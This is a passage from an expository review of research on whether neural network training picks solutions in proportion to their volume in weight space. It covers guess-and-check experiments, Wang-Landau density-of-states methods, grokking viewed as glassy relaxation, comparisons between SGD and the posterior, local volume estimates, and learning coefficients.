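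One likely reason that random solutions in Peleg and Hein's experiments did not get worse with width is that images resemble each other. In matrix factorization with linear layers, the columns of the product are the network's outputs for inputs with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Any two of these inputs are perpendicular, so a very wide network gives them unrelated outputs. Two pictures of a 7 overlap a lot, so even an infinitely wide network tends to give them similar outputs. The activation function also matters. ReLU is not anti-symmetric, and its outputs are never negative. In a two-layer factorization with standard Gaussian weights in the first layer, this leaves a correlation of 1/π (about 0.32) between entries in the same row at any width. So the theorem shows a clear case where the volume hypothesis fails, but it doesn't imply that wide image classifiers behave the same way.

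### A theorem about depth

The second theorem has the opposite outcome. It assumes a linear activation, a rank-one target, measurements that distinguish low-rank matrices, and a prior normalized so that the product of the weight matrices neither vanishes nor explodes as layers are added. Under these conditions, the probability that guess and check fits the training data but fails to generalize falls in proportion to 1/depth.

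The reason is that a long product of random matrices is nearly a matrix of rank one. Each matrix stretches some directions more than others. Over many multiplications, the largest total stretch becomes much larger than the others, so almost every output points the same way. For 5 × 5 matrices with independent Gaussian entries, the ratio of the second-largest stretch to the largest falls by about 13% per layer on average, and is typically around a thousandth after 50 layers.

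A rank-one 5 × 5 matrix has nine free numbers, compared with 25 for a general one. Fifteen suitable measurements can determine a rank-one matrix but leave ten dimensions of a general matrix undetermined. If nearly all of the prior volume consists of matrices close to rank one, most draws that fit the measurements must be close to the target.

The depth needed depends on the width. For 100 × 100 Gaussian matrices, the second stretch loses only about 0.5% per layer, so the same effect takes about 28 times as many layers. The two theorems are therefore compatible, since one applies when a network of fixed depth gets wider and the other when a network of fixed width gets deeper.

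The second theorem assumes a target of the kind that deep products favour, so it doesn't conflict with Peleg and Hein's finding that deeper image classifiers got worse under guess and check. Depth concentrates the prior on a narrower range of functions. This helps if the target is among them, and otherwise makes the data harder to fit, as Peleg and Hein observed when random deep networks fitted their images less often. In the matrix model, for example, a long product would be very unlikely to produce a target with two equally strong directions.

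### Small experiments and a fixed threshold

Alexander and colleagues checked both predictions on 5 × 5 matrices with 15 measurements, in eight trials with different random seeds. As the width increased, guess and check's test error rose to about that of a random draw that ignores the data, while gradient descent kept generalizing well. Guess and check improved as the depth increased. They could not include ReLU because the search took too long. The experiments support the theorems at finite sizes, but a matrix with 25 entries is very small, even for a guess-and-check experiment.

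The limitation they stress most is the loss threshold. Randomly drawn continuous weights almost never fit real-valued measurements exactly, so guess and check accepts any draw whose training loss is below a threshold. Both theorems assume that this threshold stays fixed as the network grows. In practice, the network's size is fixed and training lowers the loss, often very close to zero.

The bound in the proof of the width theorem divides the error of the Gaussian approximation, which is of order 1/√k for width k, by the prior probability of fitting the data. If that probability is one in a million, then ignoring constants the bound is uninformative until the width reaches about 10^12. A stricter threshold lowers the probability and requires an even greater width. The bound is probably very loose, because the effect appeared in the experiments at widths small enough to simulate. Even so,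 the theorem doesn't settle whether guess and check would generalize in a network of fixed width if it accepted only draws that fit the data almost perfectly.

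## Measuring how many solutions generalize

Guess and check becomes infeasible for larger training sets because each new example shrinks the solution volume. For the image classifiers that Pakman and colleagues studied, going from 30 labelled digits to 300 would shrink the volume by a factor of more than 10^47, even if a typical solution to the first 30 already got two thirds of new digits right.

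Physicists had the same problem with rare states of magnets. In 2001 Fugao Wang and David Landau published an algorithm that measures how much larger one volume is than a neighbouring one. It can then multiply many moderate ratios together instead of waiting for one extremely rare event.

### The density of states

The quantity to measure is g(A, Q), the number of weight settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. With continuous weights, it is a volume. The perceptron with three ±1 weights is small enough to write out the whole table. After the labelled inputs (1,1,1) and (1,1,−1), its eight settings divide as follows:

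| Training inputs right | Test accuracy | Number of settings g |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 50% | 1 |
| 1 | 50% | 4 |
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 0 | 0% | 1 |

Only the rows where the network gets both training inputs right matter for the volume hypothesis. In a large network, g has a narrow peak among the settings that fit all the training data, so a typical solution almost certainly has a test accuracy close to that peak. The volume hypothesis predicts that the peak lies at high accuracy. Training might sample solutions in proportion to their volume if trained networks have an accuracy near the peak, but not if their accuracy is clearly different.

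### The Wang-Landau algorithm

The algorithm is a random walk through weight space that keeps a running estimate of g for every cell, meaning every combination of training and test accuracy. All the estimates start at 1. In the version that Pakman and colleagues used for ±1 weights, each step goes like this:

1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, and compute the training and test accuracy of the new network.
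2. Move to the new network with probability min(1, g_old/g_new), where g_old and g_new are the current estimates for the old and new cells. Otherwise stay put.
3. Multiply the estimate for the cell where the walk now is by a factor f, which starts at e ≈ 2.718, and add one to that cell's visit count.
4. From time to time, check whether the visit counts are nearly flat, for example whether the lowest is at least 80% of the average. If so, reset the counts to zero, replace f with its square root, and continue.

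If the estimates were exact, the walk would visit each weight setting with probability proportional to 1/g, and so spend equal time in every cell. In the small example, the cell with four settings would get a fifth of the visits, although it holds half the settings. A cell whose estimate is too low gets too many visits, and each visit raises the estimate. The correction is strong at first. After three visits, a cell's estimate is e³ ≈ 20, and the walk accepts a move back into it from an unvisited cell only 5% of the time. This drives the walk into regions that random draws would never reach.

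Large values of f give a rough estimate quickly, and smaller values refine it. Pakman and colleagues stopped once ln f had fallen to 2^−17, at which point each visit changed an estimate by less than one part in 100,000.

A flat histogram shows that the walk has visited every cell equally often, but not that it has reached every part of each cell. This could matter for ±1 weights, since nearly all solutions of the binary perceptron are isolated. Pakman and colleagues let the walk make up to five training errors, so it can travel between solutions that no single move connects. They also use four independent runs on a training set of 30 images to show how much the estimates vary. Such runs would probably reveal whether walks get stuck in different places, but not whether they all miss the same region.

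In *Density of states in neural networks* (2024), Mele, Menichetti and colleagues used the algorithm to count how many ±1 weight settings of small networks give each level of training error. A perceptron with 100 of these weights has about 1.3 × 10^30 settings, and checking them all at one per nanosecond would take more than 10^13 years. The walks covered the whole range of errors, so the counts had to add up to 2^N for N weights, which fixed their overall scale.

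For random inputs labelled by a teacher, Mele and colleagues found that the number of weight settings at each training error followed a bell curve centred on one half. For images of the digits 0 and 1, the counts fell almost linearly on either side of the centre. For artificial data made from two clouds of points far apart on opposite sides of the origin, the counts peaked at both ends of the range, so most weight settings classified the data almost entirely right or almost entirely wrong. The volume of solutions therefore depends heavily on the structure of the inputs, which Gardner's calculation leaves out because it assumes random inputs. Mele and colleagues did not record test accuracy, so their counts do not show how many of the solutions generalize.

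### Parallel walkers and continuous weights

A single walker takes a long time to cover a wide range of test accuracies, so Pakman and colleagues divided the range into overlapping windows, such as 62.0–65.9% and 64.0–67.9%, and gave each window its own walker on its own graphics processor (GPU). Walkers in overlapping windows can occasionally exchange networks, a technique called replica exchange, which gives a network stuck in one window another way out. Each walker estimates g only up to a constant factor, so Pakman and colleagues shifted the curves of ln g up or down until the curves agreed in the overlaps.

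Each step requires computing the accuracy on the full training set and on 10,000 test images. A walker takes about 1.5 million steps an hour, and the runs with 300 or 600 training images took between 274 and 645 hours (almost 27 days). The longest run covered only six levels of training accuracy and a ten-point range of test accuracy.

Continuous weights allow a faster method, because the gradient shows which way to move. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, describe a version based on molecular dynamics, the simulation of moving particles. It treats each weight w_i as the position of a particle and moves all of them at once according to

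d²w_i/dt² = −∂S/∂w_i,

where S = ln g is the current estimate of the entropy. S depends on the weights through the training loss and the test accuracy. By the chain rule, the force is therefore the ordinary gradient of the loss, multiplied by how steeply S changes with the loss, plus a similar term for test accuracy. Test accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so the method substitutes a smooth approximation.

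After each step, the algorithm adds a small bump to S at the network's current loss and accuracy, which pushes the network away from combinations it has already visited. The bumps grow at first and later shrink in inverse proportion to time, which plays the same role as reducing f. Friction and random kicks keep the particles' average energy constant. The weights also bounce off the walls of a box, which keeps the volume finite.

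### Typical networks that beat trained ones

Yang, Zhang and colleagues applied molecular dynamics to four learning tasks in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability* (2025; published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in April 2026). They kept every weight within 2/√W of zero, where W is the network's width, so the limit is about 0.7 at a width of 8 and 0.06 at a width of 1,000. The prior is uniform over this range, which is similar to the usual range of starting weights.

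At each level of training loss, Yang and colleagues found the test performance with the highest entropy and compared it with the performance of conventionally trained networks. The high-entropy networks generally did as well or better, which they call the high-entropy advantage. In one comparison, which used 250 MNIST images and a network with only 362 weights, the high-entropy networks had a test accuracy of 76%, against 68% for networks that SGD had trained to the same loss.

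The advantage was larger in narrow networks. In a regression task on spiral-shaped data, it disappeared at a width of 1,000. That comparison was with Adam, a variant of SGD that adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

The same group had seen the effect earlier in a much smaller problem. In *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, Ge Zhang (2022) trained networks on 40 points to tell apart the two arms of a spiral. The networks had three or four hidden layers of six or eight neurons, with 116 to 258 weights and biases in total. Typical networks classified 83% to 87% of new points correctly, while networks trained with Adam to the same loss classified 71% to 78% correctly. Longer training narrowed the difference only slightly.

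Fixing the training loss differs from requiring zero training error. Scaling up the weights can lower the loss without changing any classification, but if the weights are confined to a box, scaling can lower it only so far, and a very low loss also requires some margin. Solutions with a larger margin often generalize better, so a typical network at low loss may generalize better than a typical network with zero training error. This cannot fully explain the high accuracies, because Zhang also found them among networks with zero training error.

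### Typical networks that do worse than trained ones

Pakman and colleagues used networks with ±1 weights and required a perfect fit. Their base model has a convolutional layer, a hidden layer of 64 neurons and 75,958 weights. A deeper model with a second convolutional layer has 76,282 weights, and a wider model with twice as many hidden neurons has 151,862. The images come from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, and each dataset has ten classes.

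The trained networks for comparison came from BinaryConnect, an algorithm that stores a continuous value for each weight and uses only its sign when the network computes an output. Pakman and colleagues ran it both with the full training set at every step (gradient descent) and with small batches (SGD). The results for the base model with gradient descent were:

| Data | Training images | Typical solution | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio of test errors |
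|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

Typical solutions always do better than chance (10%) and worse than trained networks. Pakman and colleagues emphasize that the gap to trained networks generally shrinks as the training set grows. It shrinks in every comparison from 30 to 300 images, but the trend is less clear from 300 to 600. Over that range, the gap to gradient descent grows from 8.3 to 12.6 points for the deeper model on MNIST, and the gap to SGD grows in three of the six combinations of model and data.

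The trend also depends on how one measures the gap. A difference in percentage points has to shrink eventually if both accuracies approach 100%, but the ratio of errors can still grow. On MNIST, the base model's typical solutions make 1.7 times as many errors as those found by gradient descent when both use 30 images, and 2.2 times as many when both use 600. The ratio also rises for the other two models. On Fashion-MNIST it falls for all three, so the gap narrows by both measures only on that dataset.

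The peak of the density of states also narrows with more data, in every model and on both data sets. This makes it rarer for a solution to lie a given distance above the peak. Trained networks can therefore get closer to typical solutions in accuracy while still occupying a very small share of the solution volume.

### Does the amount of data explain the disagreement?

Pakman and colleagues suggest that the earlier experiments disagreed because they used different amounts of data. Peleg and Hein, who found a clear advantage for SGD, used at most 32 training examples, while Yang and colleagues used larger sets. On this view, the optimizer matters most when data are scarce, and the architecture increasingly determines the result as the amount of data grows.

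These results do not support training set size as a complete explanation. In their MNIST experiment, Yang and colleagues used 250 images, fewer than the 300 with which Pakman and colleagues found typical solutions 8 to 17 percentage points behind gradient descent. Zhang's typical networks were ahead with only 40 training examples.

| Experiment | Training examples | Weights | Examples per weight | Typical | Trained |
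|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein, digits 0 and 7 | 16 | over 10,000, continuous | under 0.002 | 82.8% | 96.3% |
| Zhang, spirals | 40 | 116–258, continuous | 0.16–0.34 | 83–87% | 71–78% |
| Yang and colleagues, MNIST | 250 | 362, continuous | 0.69 | 76% | 68% |
| Pakman and colleagues, MNIST base model | 300 | 75,958, binary | 0.004 | 66.6% | 83.2% |

The load, or number of examples per weight, separates these four results better than the number of examples does. Typical networks do better in the two experiments with a high load and worse in the two with a low load. This pattern would also fit the shrinking gap in Pakman and colleagues' networks, where the load rises with the data, and the fading advantage in wide networks, where the load falls. But the four experiments also differ in other ways, so they are weak evidence for any single cause.

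The networks also use different types of weight. Results for ±1 weights may not carry over to continuous ones, and Pakman and colleagues present their networks as a simplified case. The networks differ in size by a factor of more than 200. A network with 362 weights may be hard to train, in which case the typical solutions could do better than the trained ones because the optimizer does badly.

The choice of optimizer and its settings can also change the result, as the scale of the starting weights did in Peleg and Hein's experiment. An advantage over one training run therefore does not establish an advantage over training in general. Separating these causes would require measuring the density of states for one network with both kinds of weights, then varying the network's size and the number of examples independently, with a well-tuned optimizer at each setting.

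The effects of width and depth are just as inconsistent. Zhang found that typical networks get better with depth and worse with width, which matches what Alexander and colleagues proved for matrix factorization. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, depth hurt and width made little difference. Pakman and colleagues report that width helped slightly in five of six comparisons, while depth helped in three and hurt in three. They attribute the discrepancies to the particular networks and data sets.

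### Grokking as slow relaxation

The experiments so far compare typical solutions with networks at the end of training, but in some tasks a network's accuracy on new questions changes greatly long after it has fitted the training data. Alethea Power and colleagues reported this effect, called grokking, in 2022. They found that small transformers learning arithmetic can quickly reach nearly perfect training accuracy, stay close to chance on new questions for a long time, and then abruptly start answering them correctly.

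Zhang and colleagues measured the density of states for a one-layer transformer on three such tasks. In the easiest, the network receives two whole numbers x and y from 0 to 66 and must output the remainder of x + y after division by 67. For 40 and 50, the answer is 23. Half of the 4,489 possible pairs served as training data. The other tasks replace x + y with x² + y, which is harder to learn, and x³ + xy² + y, on which the network never generalized.

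They recorded the entropy as a function of the test accuracy and the logarithm of the training loss, with separate limits on the weights in each layer. The three maps took 60, 80 and 20 million updates, at about 100 GPU hours per million, so the map for addition used about 6,000 GPU hours. Training one such network with AdamW, a version of Adam that also steadily shrinks the weights, takes under three minutes on one of the same GPUs.

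In the two learnable tasks, typical (highest-entropy) networks at low training loss generalize well. A network trained with AdamW first reaches a low loss while its test accuracy stays near zero, and only then does its test accuracy rise, at nearly constant loss. It therefore generalizes far worse than typical networks during the memorizing phase but ends up close to them. In the unlearnable task, typical networks fail to generalize as well. The network has hundreds of thousands of weights for about 2,240 training examples, so the results on the learnable tasks show that a low load does not by itself prevent typical solutions from generalizing.

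Zhang and colleagues compare this to glass. If a liquid cools quickly enough, its molecules get stuck in a disordered arrangement before they can settle into an ordered one, though they can then rearrange very slowly. Training loss corresponds to energy, and its fast drop to rapid cooling. Once the loss is small, so are its gradients, and the weights hardly move. On this reading, the memorizing network is an atypical solution, and grokking is its slow drift towards the region that contains most of the volume.

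Zhang and colleagues tested the analogy in two ways. First, they rescaled the weights after every step to keep their overall norm at 30, which was already known to suppress grokking. The training path then stayed just below the highest-entropy curve, as the analogy predicts for a slowly cooled liquid. Second, they trained with a new optimizer, WanD, which applies the molecular-dynamics method to the training loss, without test data. The network generalized on the addition task after about 2,000 steps, as it did with AdamW, but with almost no delay between fitting and generalizing. Its weights grew to a norm of about 175, so shrinking the weights is not necessary for generalization here. WanD is sensitive to its settings and becomes unstable near the end, and they tried it only on arithmetic.

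The analogy doesn't explain what causes the drift, and a network could end in a high-entropy region without entropy having moved it there. A random walk tends to move toward larger volumes, but an optimizer that computes exact gradients on the full data set has no randomness to explore with. AdamW also steadily shrinks the weights, which moves the network for a reason unrelated to volume.

### The dispute over a barrier

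Noa Rubin, Inbar Seroussi and Zohar Ringel argued in 2023 that grokking is a first-order phase transition, like the freezing of water. In such a transition, both states are stable against small changes, and the states between them are rare or have high loss, so the system has to cross a barrier to get from one to the other. The binary perceptron's jump to zero test error is also a first-order transition. According to Zhang and colleagues, Rubin and colleagues studied two-layer teacher-student models and found memorizing and generalizing states at two separate minima of the free energy, which combines loss and entropy.

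The entropy maps show no such barrier for modular arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues found no dip in entropy between the test accuracies of the memorizing and generalizing networks at low loss. The test accuracy of typical networks also changes continuously with the loss, whereas it would jump in a first-order transition. They conclude that grokking is slow even though training doesn't have to cross a barrier. They acknowledge that differences in architecture and data may explain why their result differs from Rubin and colleagues'.

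However, a map with two coordinates can miss a barrier because it groups together all networks with the same loss and test accuracy, even if low-loss paths do not connect them. There may be many networks with low loss and 50% test accuracy but no easy path to any of them from a memorizing network. The maps also cover only one problem size, and even a true first-order transition looks smooth in small systems.

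In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of size by training a two-layer transformer on addition modulo p for 13 primes from 53 to 251, and later for primes up to 397. They varied the share of all questions used for training and ran 50 random starts for each setting. They measured how strongly the network's internal activations concentrate in a few directions, rather than test accuracy. Their measure was the logarithm of the ratio between the variance in the five strongest directions and the variance in the rest.

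The change from diffuse to concentrated activations became sharper as p grew. For different p, the curves of a statistic describing the spread between runs crossed at nearly the same training share, around 0.39 in the first set of experiments and 0.42 in the second. The largest variance between runs kept growing with p, whereas in a gradual change it would level off. Bi and colleagues therefore favour a genuine transition over slow relaxation alone, but they could not determine its type. At the two largest primes, the statistic showed a sign of a first-order transition, but the runs did not split into the two distinct groups expected if two stable states coexisted.

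These results conflict less with the entropy maps than the labels suggest. Bi and colleagues varied the amount of data and examined the network's state late in training. Zhang and colleagues fixed the training share at one half, above both estimates of the threshold, and measured how much volume belongs to each test accuracy. Generalization could require a sharply defined minimum amount of data and proceed by a slow, barrier-free drift once that amount is available. Bi and colleagues also trained for at most 40,000 steps, so a network that would have generalized later counts as one that did not. Settling the matter would require entropy maps for several training shares on both sides of the threshold, each taking thousands of GPU hours.

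### Swapping weights to speed up generalization

In *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (August 2026), Chan, Zhang and colleagues, a group that includes several of the same physicists, examined how the weights move during grokking. They trained the one-layer transformer on x² + y modulo 67. Over the first hundred passes through the data, the distance the weights traveled in 20 passes fell by a factor of about 100. After the network memorized the training data, its path through weight space became almost straight.

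They also copied a network at different points in training, added tiny random disturbances to each copy, and followed the copies separately. Copies made at the start drifted apart in two stages, with a long plateau during memorization. Copies made later stayed similar for much longer. Glasses behave in a related way, responding more slowly the longer they have aged.

Physicists speed up simulations of glass by swapping particles of different types. Chan and colleagues did the same with weights. Whenever a layer's path became too straight, they picked about 2% of its weights at random and swapped them in pairs, undoing the swap if the training loss rose above its value at the start of training. Networks trained with Adam and these swaps reached 99% test accuracy after about 650 passes, compared with about 3,000 for AdamW without swaps. Adding large random noise to all the weights had a similar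 effect.

With the swaps, a memorizing network can reach a generalizing solution much sooner than with ordinary training. This does not show whether a barrier separates the two solutions, because random disturbances help a system both cross barriers and drift across flat regions. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases Explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, by Ersoy and Wiesner and also from 2026, attributes the benefit of noise to barrier crossing. Chan and colleagues did not measure any volumes, and they leave open whether the swaps would help outside modular arithmetic.

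## Volumes of functions and of single trained networks

Each entropy map of grokking took thousands of GPU hours for a transformer with a single layer. Such maps would take far too much computation for large networks, so researchers instead estimate the probability of one particular function, the volume of the region around one trained network, or how fast that region shrinks as the tolerated loss falls.

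### How often training finds a given function

Mingard and colleagues tested directly whether SGD picks functions in proportion to their volume. They trained the same network a million times from different random weights, counted how often it arrived at each function, and compared these frequencies with the posterior. The network had two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and learned to tell even digits from odd ones, using 10,000 MNIST images. Each run stopped as soon as the network classified every training image correctly. Two runs counted as reaching the same function if the trained networks gave the same labels to 100 test images, which leaves 2^100, or about 10^30, possible functions.

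The posterior is harder to obtain, since guess and check would never fit 10,000 images. Mingard and colleagues approximated it with the posterior of an infinitely wide network. When the weights are random, such a network is a Gaussian process, meaning its outputs on any set of images are jointly Gaussian. The architecture and the prior determine how strongly the outputs on any two images are correlated, and one can calculate the correlations without drawing any weights. Because of these correlations, a label on one image carries information about similar images. If the outputs on two images have a correlation of 0.9, a + on one makes a + on the other 86% likely.

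With many training images there is still an exact formula, provided one treats the labels as target values of +1 and −1. Let y be the list of training labels, and let K_SS, K_TS and K_TT hold the covariances among the training images, between test and training images, and among the test images. Given the labels, the test outputs are again Gaussian, with

mean K_TS (K_SS + s²I)^−1 y and covariance K_TT − K_TS (K_SS + s²I)^−1 K_ST,

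where I is the identity matrix, K_ST is K_TS transposed, and s² is the variance of the misfit that the model tolerates. Drawing outputs for the 100 test images and keeping only their signs gives one function. Mingard and colleagues drew a million.

The two sets of frequencies agreed closely. The SGD networks misclassified 1.88% of the test images on average, and the posterior draws 1.61%. The two samples shared 913 functions, which made up 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior draws. A few dozen functions accounted for 90% of each sample. The average function that fits the training data has a posterior probability of about 10^−30, yet for the functions in the samples, the SGD and posterior probabilities typically agreed within a factor of ten.

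The match was similar for convolutional networks on clothing images, a recurrent network on film reviews, and several variants of SGD. It became closer as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images. That trend is consistent with Peleg and Hein's results, where SGD differed clearly from guess and check with only 16 images.

A factor of ten still allows differences that matter in practice. With the Adam optimizer, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the test error from 1.13% to 2.67%, although batch size does not affect the posterior. Mingard and colleagues call this a second-order effect, which is fair on a scale of 30 orders of magnitude, but it more than doubles the number of errors.

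### Where the agreement fails

When Mingard and colleagues randomized 20% of the training labels, the trained networks had a test error of 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for the posterior draws. Training found the functions that made up 99.3% of the posterior draws, but only 24.3% of the training runs ended at a function that appeared among those draws.

They explain this by the size of the differences in volume between functions. If one function has a vastly larger volume than another, more of SGD's starting points probably lead to it, whatever the details of the optimizer. Random labels make these differences smaller, so the optimizer's details matter more. On this account, SGD approximates sampling from the posterior only when the posterior is strongly concentrated on a few functions.

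Critics doubted that even the close agreement would extend to harder problems. The test images come from the same source as the training images, so two methods that both get 98% of them right can disagree on only a few. The paper's own data strengthen this objection. Errors on different images were nearly independent, so one can roughly predict the frequencies of all 913 shared functions from 100 numbers, the chance of misclassifying each image.

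Critics also objected that the Gaussian process leaves out feature learning, which is probably a large part of why practical networks succeed. Its posterior is not exactly that of the finite network that SGD trained. Mingard and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Wenzel and colleagues that approximated the posterior of finite networks by Monte Carlo sampling and found larger differences from SGD.

### What makes simple functions common

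A strongly biased posterior requires a strongly biased prior. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, varied the prior's bias to examine how strong it has to be. They again used networks with seven binary inputs, and measured a function's complexity K as the compressed size of its output table in bits.

The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, so nearly all functions are complex. But with ordinary random weights, the probability of any one function falls roughly as 2^−K. The two effects cancel, so a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. A slightly weaker bias would be far less useful. If the probability fell as 2^(−0.8K), functions with complexity K would together have a volume proportional to 2^(0.2K), and a complexity of 100 bits would be about a thousand times as common as one of 50 bits.

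Larger random weights weaken the bias toward simple functions in networks with tanh neurons, whose output levels off at −1 and 1. Each layer then amplifies small differences between inputs until similar inputs get unrelated outputs, a regime physicists call chaotic. Mingard and colleagues made the spread of the weights eight times larger in a ten-layer network. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but most random networks computed complex ones.

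They then trained both versions on half of the 128 inputs. The chaotic network fitted the training data but generalized much worse than the other when the true rule was simple. Both networks did badly when the rule was very complex. Larger weights and more layers also raised the test error on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

The same distribution serves as the prior and supplies the starting weights, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Large starting weights can harm SGD without any change in the prior over functions, as they did in Peleg and Hein's ReLU networks. However, Mingard and colleagues predicted the complexity of the trained networks from volumes alone. They multiplied the prior probability of each complexity by (1 − e)^m, where m is the number of training examples and e is the test error of the most accurate functions at that complexity. This is nearly the annealed calculation for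 the perceptron. The predictions captured the main features of the SGD results for both spreads of weights, so the prior probably accounts for most of the difference between those results.

The test covers only small networks and a few image tasks. Mingard and colleagues expect the optimizer's own biases, including feature learning, to matter much more in models such as GPT-4.

### The region around one trained network

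Counting functions means training thousands of networks, which is impractical for a language model. Scherlis and Belrose instead estimate the volume around a single trained network. They start from its weights, move in a straight line in a random direction, and record the distance r at which the network's behaviour has changed by a set amount. They measure this change by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the output probabilities of the original and altered networks, averaged over a set of inputs. The usual threshold is 0.01 nats, a very small change. The method needs no correct labels because it compares the altered network only with the original.

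The set of points that such straight lines can reach has the volume

B × average of r^N over all directions,

where N is the number of weights and B is the volume of an N-dimensional ball with radius 1. This is ordinary volume. To get the volume under a Gaussian prior, Scherlis and Belrose weight each stretch of a line by the prior's density there.

Because each line's length is raised to the power N, the longest lines dominate the average. In a network with a million weights, a line that is 1% longer than another contributes about 10^4,321 times as much. The average over 100 lines is therefore practically the longest line's contribution divided by 100, and the sample almost certainly misses directions with even longer lines.

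An ellipsoid with 1,000 dimensions shows how large the error can be. Suppose half of its axes have radius 1 and the other half radius 10. Its volume equals that of a ball whose radius is the geometric mean of these radii, 3.16. A random direction has about equal components along the short and long axes, and the short ones determine where it leaves the ellipsoid. The distance r to the boundary in that direction is given by 1/r² = ½ × 1 + ½ × 1/100, so r is only about 1.41. A volume estimate from a typical direction is therefore about 10^352 times too small. The average over all directions is still correct, because extremely rare directions that lie almost entirely along the long axes make up the difference.

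Large overestimates, by contrast, are very unlikely, because Markov's inequality limits the chance of overestimating the volume by a factor of 10^m or more to at most 10^−m. If two ways of choosing directions give different results for the same network, the larger result is almost certainly closer to the truth.

Scherlis and Belrose improve the estimate by choosing long directions more often and then correcting for that choice. In the ellipsoid, stretching the random directions tenfold along the long axes would make every line give the exact volume. For real networks, they use the running average of the squared gradient that the Adam optimizer already keeps for each weight during training. A small average suggests that changing the weight has little effect. This raised the estimates far more than adding random lines could have. Surprisingly, the full matrix of second derivatives, which also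 describes how weights interact, hardly helped in a small test network.

### Poisoned networks and language models

Scherlis and Belrose tested whether networks that generalize badly have smaller volumes by training two copies of an image classifier with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10. One copy's loss included an extra term that rewarded mistakes on a separate set of images. This "poisoned" network fitted the ordinary training images as well as the other network did, but it generalized worse and had a smaller local volume. The difference in volume appeared even when they measured behaviour only on the ordinary training images.

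For much of training, the poisoned network instead had the larger volume. This lasted until about step 30,000, around when the loss on ordinary test images and the loss on the separate "poison" images diverged strongly. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the extra term at first only slowed learning. A large local volume can therefore also mean that a network has not learned much yet. In the language model Pythia 31M, the volume also fell throughout training, quickly at first and then smoothly.

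These results fit the volume hypothesis, but a local volume is only part of what determines where training ends. For two regions A and B with low training loss,

P(training ends in A) / P(training ends in B) = [vol(A) / vol(B)] × [density in A / density in B],

where "density" means how often training ends in a region relative to the region's prior volume. Scherlis and Belrose think that the volume ratio usually matters more than the density ratio, but their experiments measure only the former. It also remains unknown how close even the improved estimates are to the true volumes. And the method finds only the part of a region that straight lines from one network can reach, so it misses distant weight settings that compute the same function, such as those with reordered neurons.

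### Good solutions with small volumes

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* compares networks trained on different amounts of correctly labelled data. For MNIST, Fan and colleagues took one network trained on 60 images and another trained on all 60,000, both of which fit the 60 images. They used 500 random directions to measure the region around each network where the loss on those 60 images stays below 0.1. The region was much larger around the network trained on 60 images, although that network's test accuracy was only about 68%, compared with 98% for the other.

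A network with a small volume can therefore still generalize well. The network trained on 60,000 images and a poisoned network both satisfy many more constraints than the 60 images impose, which leaves less freedom to change their weights. The extra constraints are useful in the first network but harmful in the poisoned one. Incorrectly labelled images shrank the volume more than the same number of correctly labelled ones.

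The result may also explain why SGD doesn't find the better solution when it trains on only 60 images. With more data, the large region around the poor solution disappears, because the networks in it misclassify many of the new images. In the image tasks, the network trained on a given amount of data nearly always had a larger volume, measured on that data, than networks trained on more data.

Volumes shrank in a regular way as the amount of data grew. For a fully connected network on MNIST, the longest distance in any sampled direction fell roughly as the number of images to the power −0.18, so ten times as many images make it about a third shorter. In a network with 100,000 weights, the same increase in data would reduce the estimated volume by a factor of around 10^18,000.

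The pattern did not hold for two other tasks, arithmetic modulo 97 and classification of spiral-shaped data. With enough training data, training sometimes found solutions with less volume than those from larger data sets. During grokking, the local volume fell steadily while test accuracy rose. This may not contradict the entropy maps for modular arithmetic, in which generalizing networks fill most of the low-loss volume, because the maps add up the volume of all networks with the same accuracy, while Fan and colleagues measured the region around one network at a time. Many small regions can have more total volume than a few large ones. This explanation is still untested, since nobody has counted the regions and the two experiments used different architectures.

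### How fast the volume shrinks

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, describes a region by how its volume changes as the tolerated loss becomes smaller. Let V(ε) be the volume of the weights near a solution whose loss exceeds the solution's by at most ε. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (ln 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant and m is a whole number, usually less important than λ. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. A few simple losses show how it behaves:

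| Loss near the minimum | Volume with loss below ε | λ |
|---|---|---|
| w² | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |
| w₁² + w₂² | πε | 1 |
| (w₁w₂)², weights between −1 and 1 | about 2ε^(1/2) ln(1/ε) | 1/2 |

The last row describes a two-layer linear network with one weight per layer, whose correct output is always zero. Either weight can take any value as long as the other is close to zero. The network has two weights, but apart from the logarithm, its low-loss volume shrinks as if it had one. For an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum with N weights, λ is N/2. Symmetries and unused weights make λ smaller, and a smaller λ means that more volume remains at very low loss.

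According to *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026), mathematicians have exact formulas for the learning coefficients of linear networks and some special cases with three layers, but no general formula even for three layers.

### Trading loss against volume

The coefficient matters because it determines, together with the loss, how much posterior probability a region receives. With n training examples and an average loss L per example, the posterior multiplies the prior by exp(−nL). Around a solution, only weights with an excess loss of up to about 1/n keep most of their probability, and their volume is roughly (1/n)^λ. The region's total is therefore about exp(−nL) × n^(−λ). Its negative logarithm is the region's free energy,

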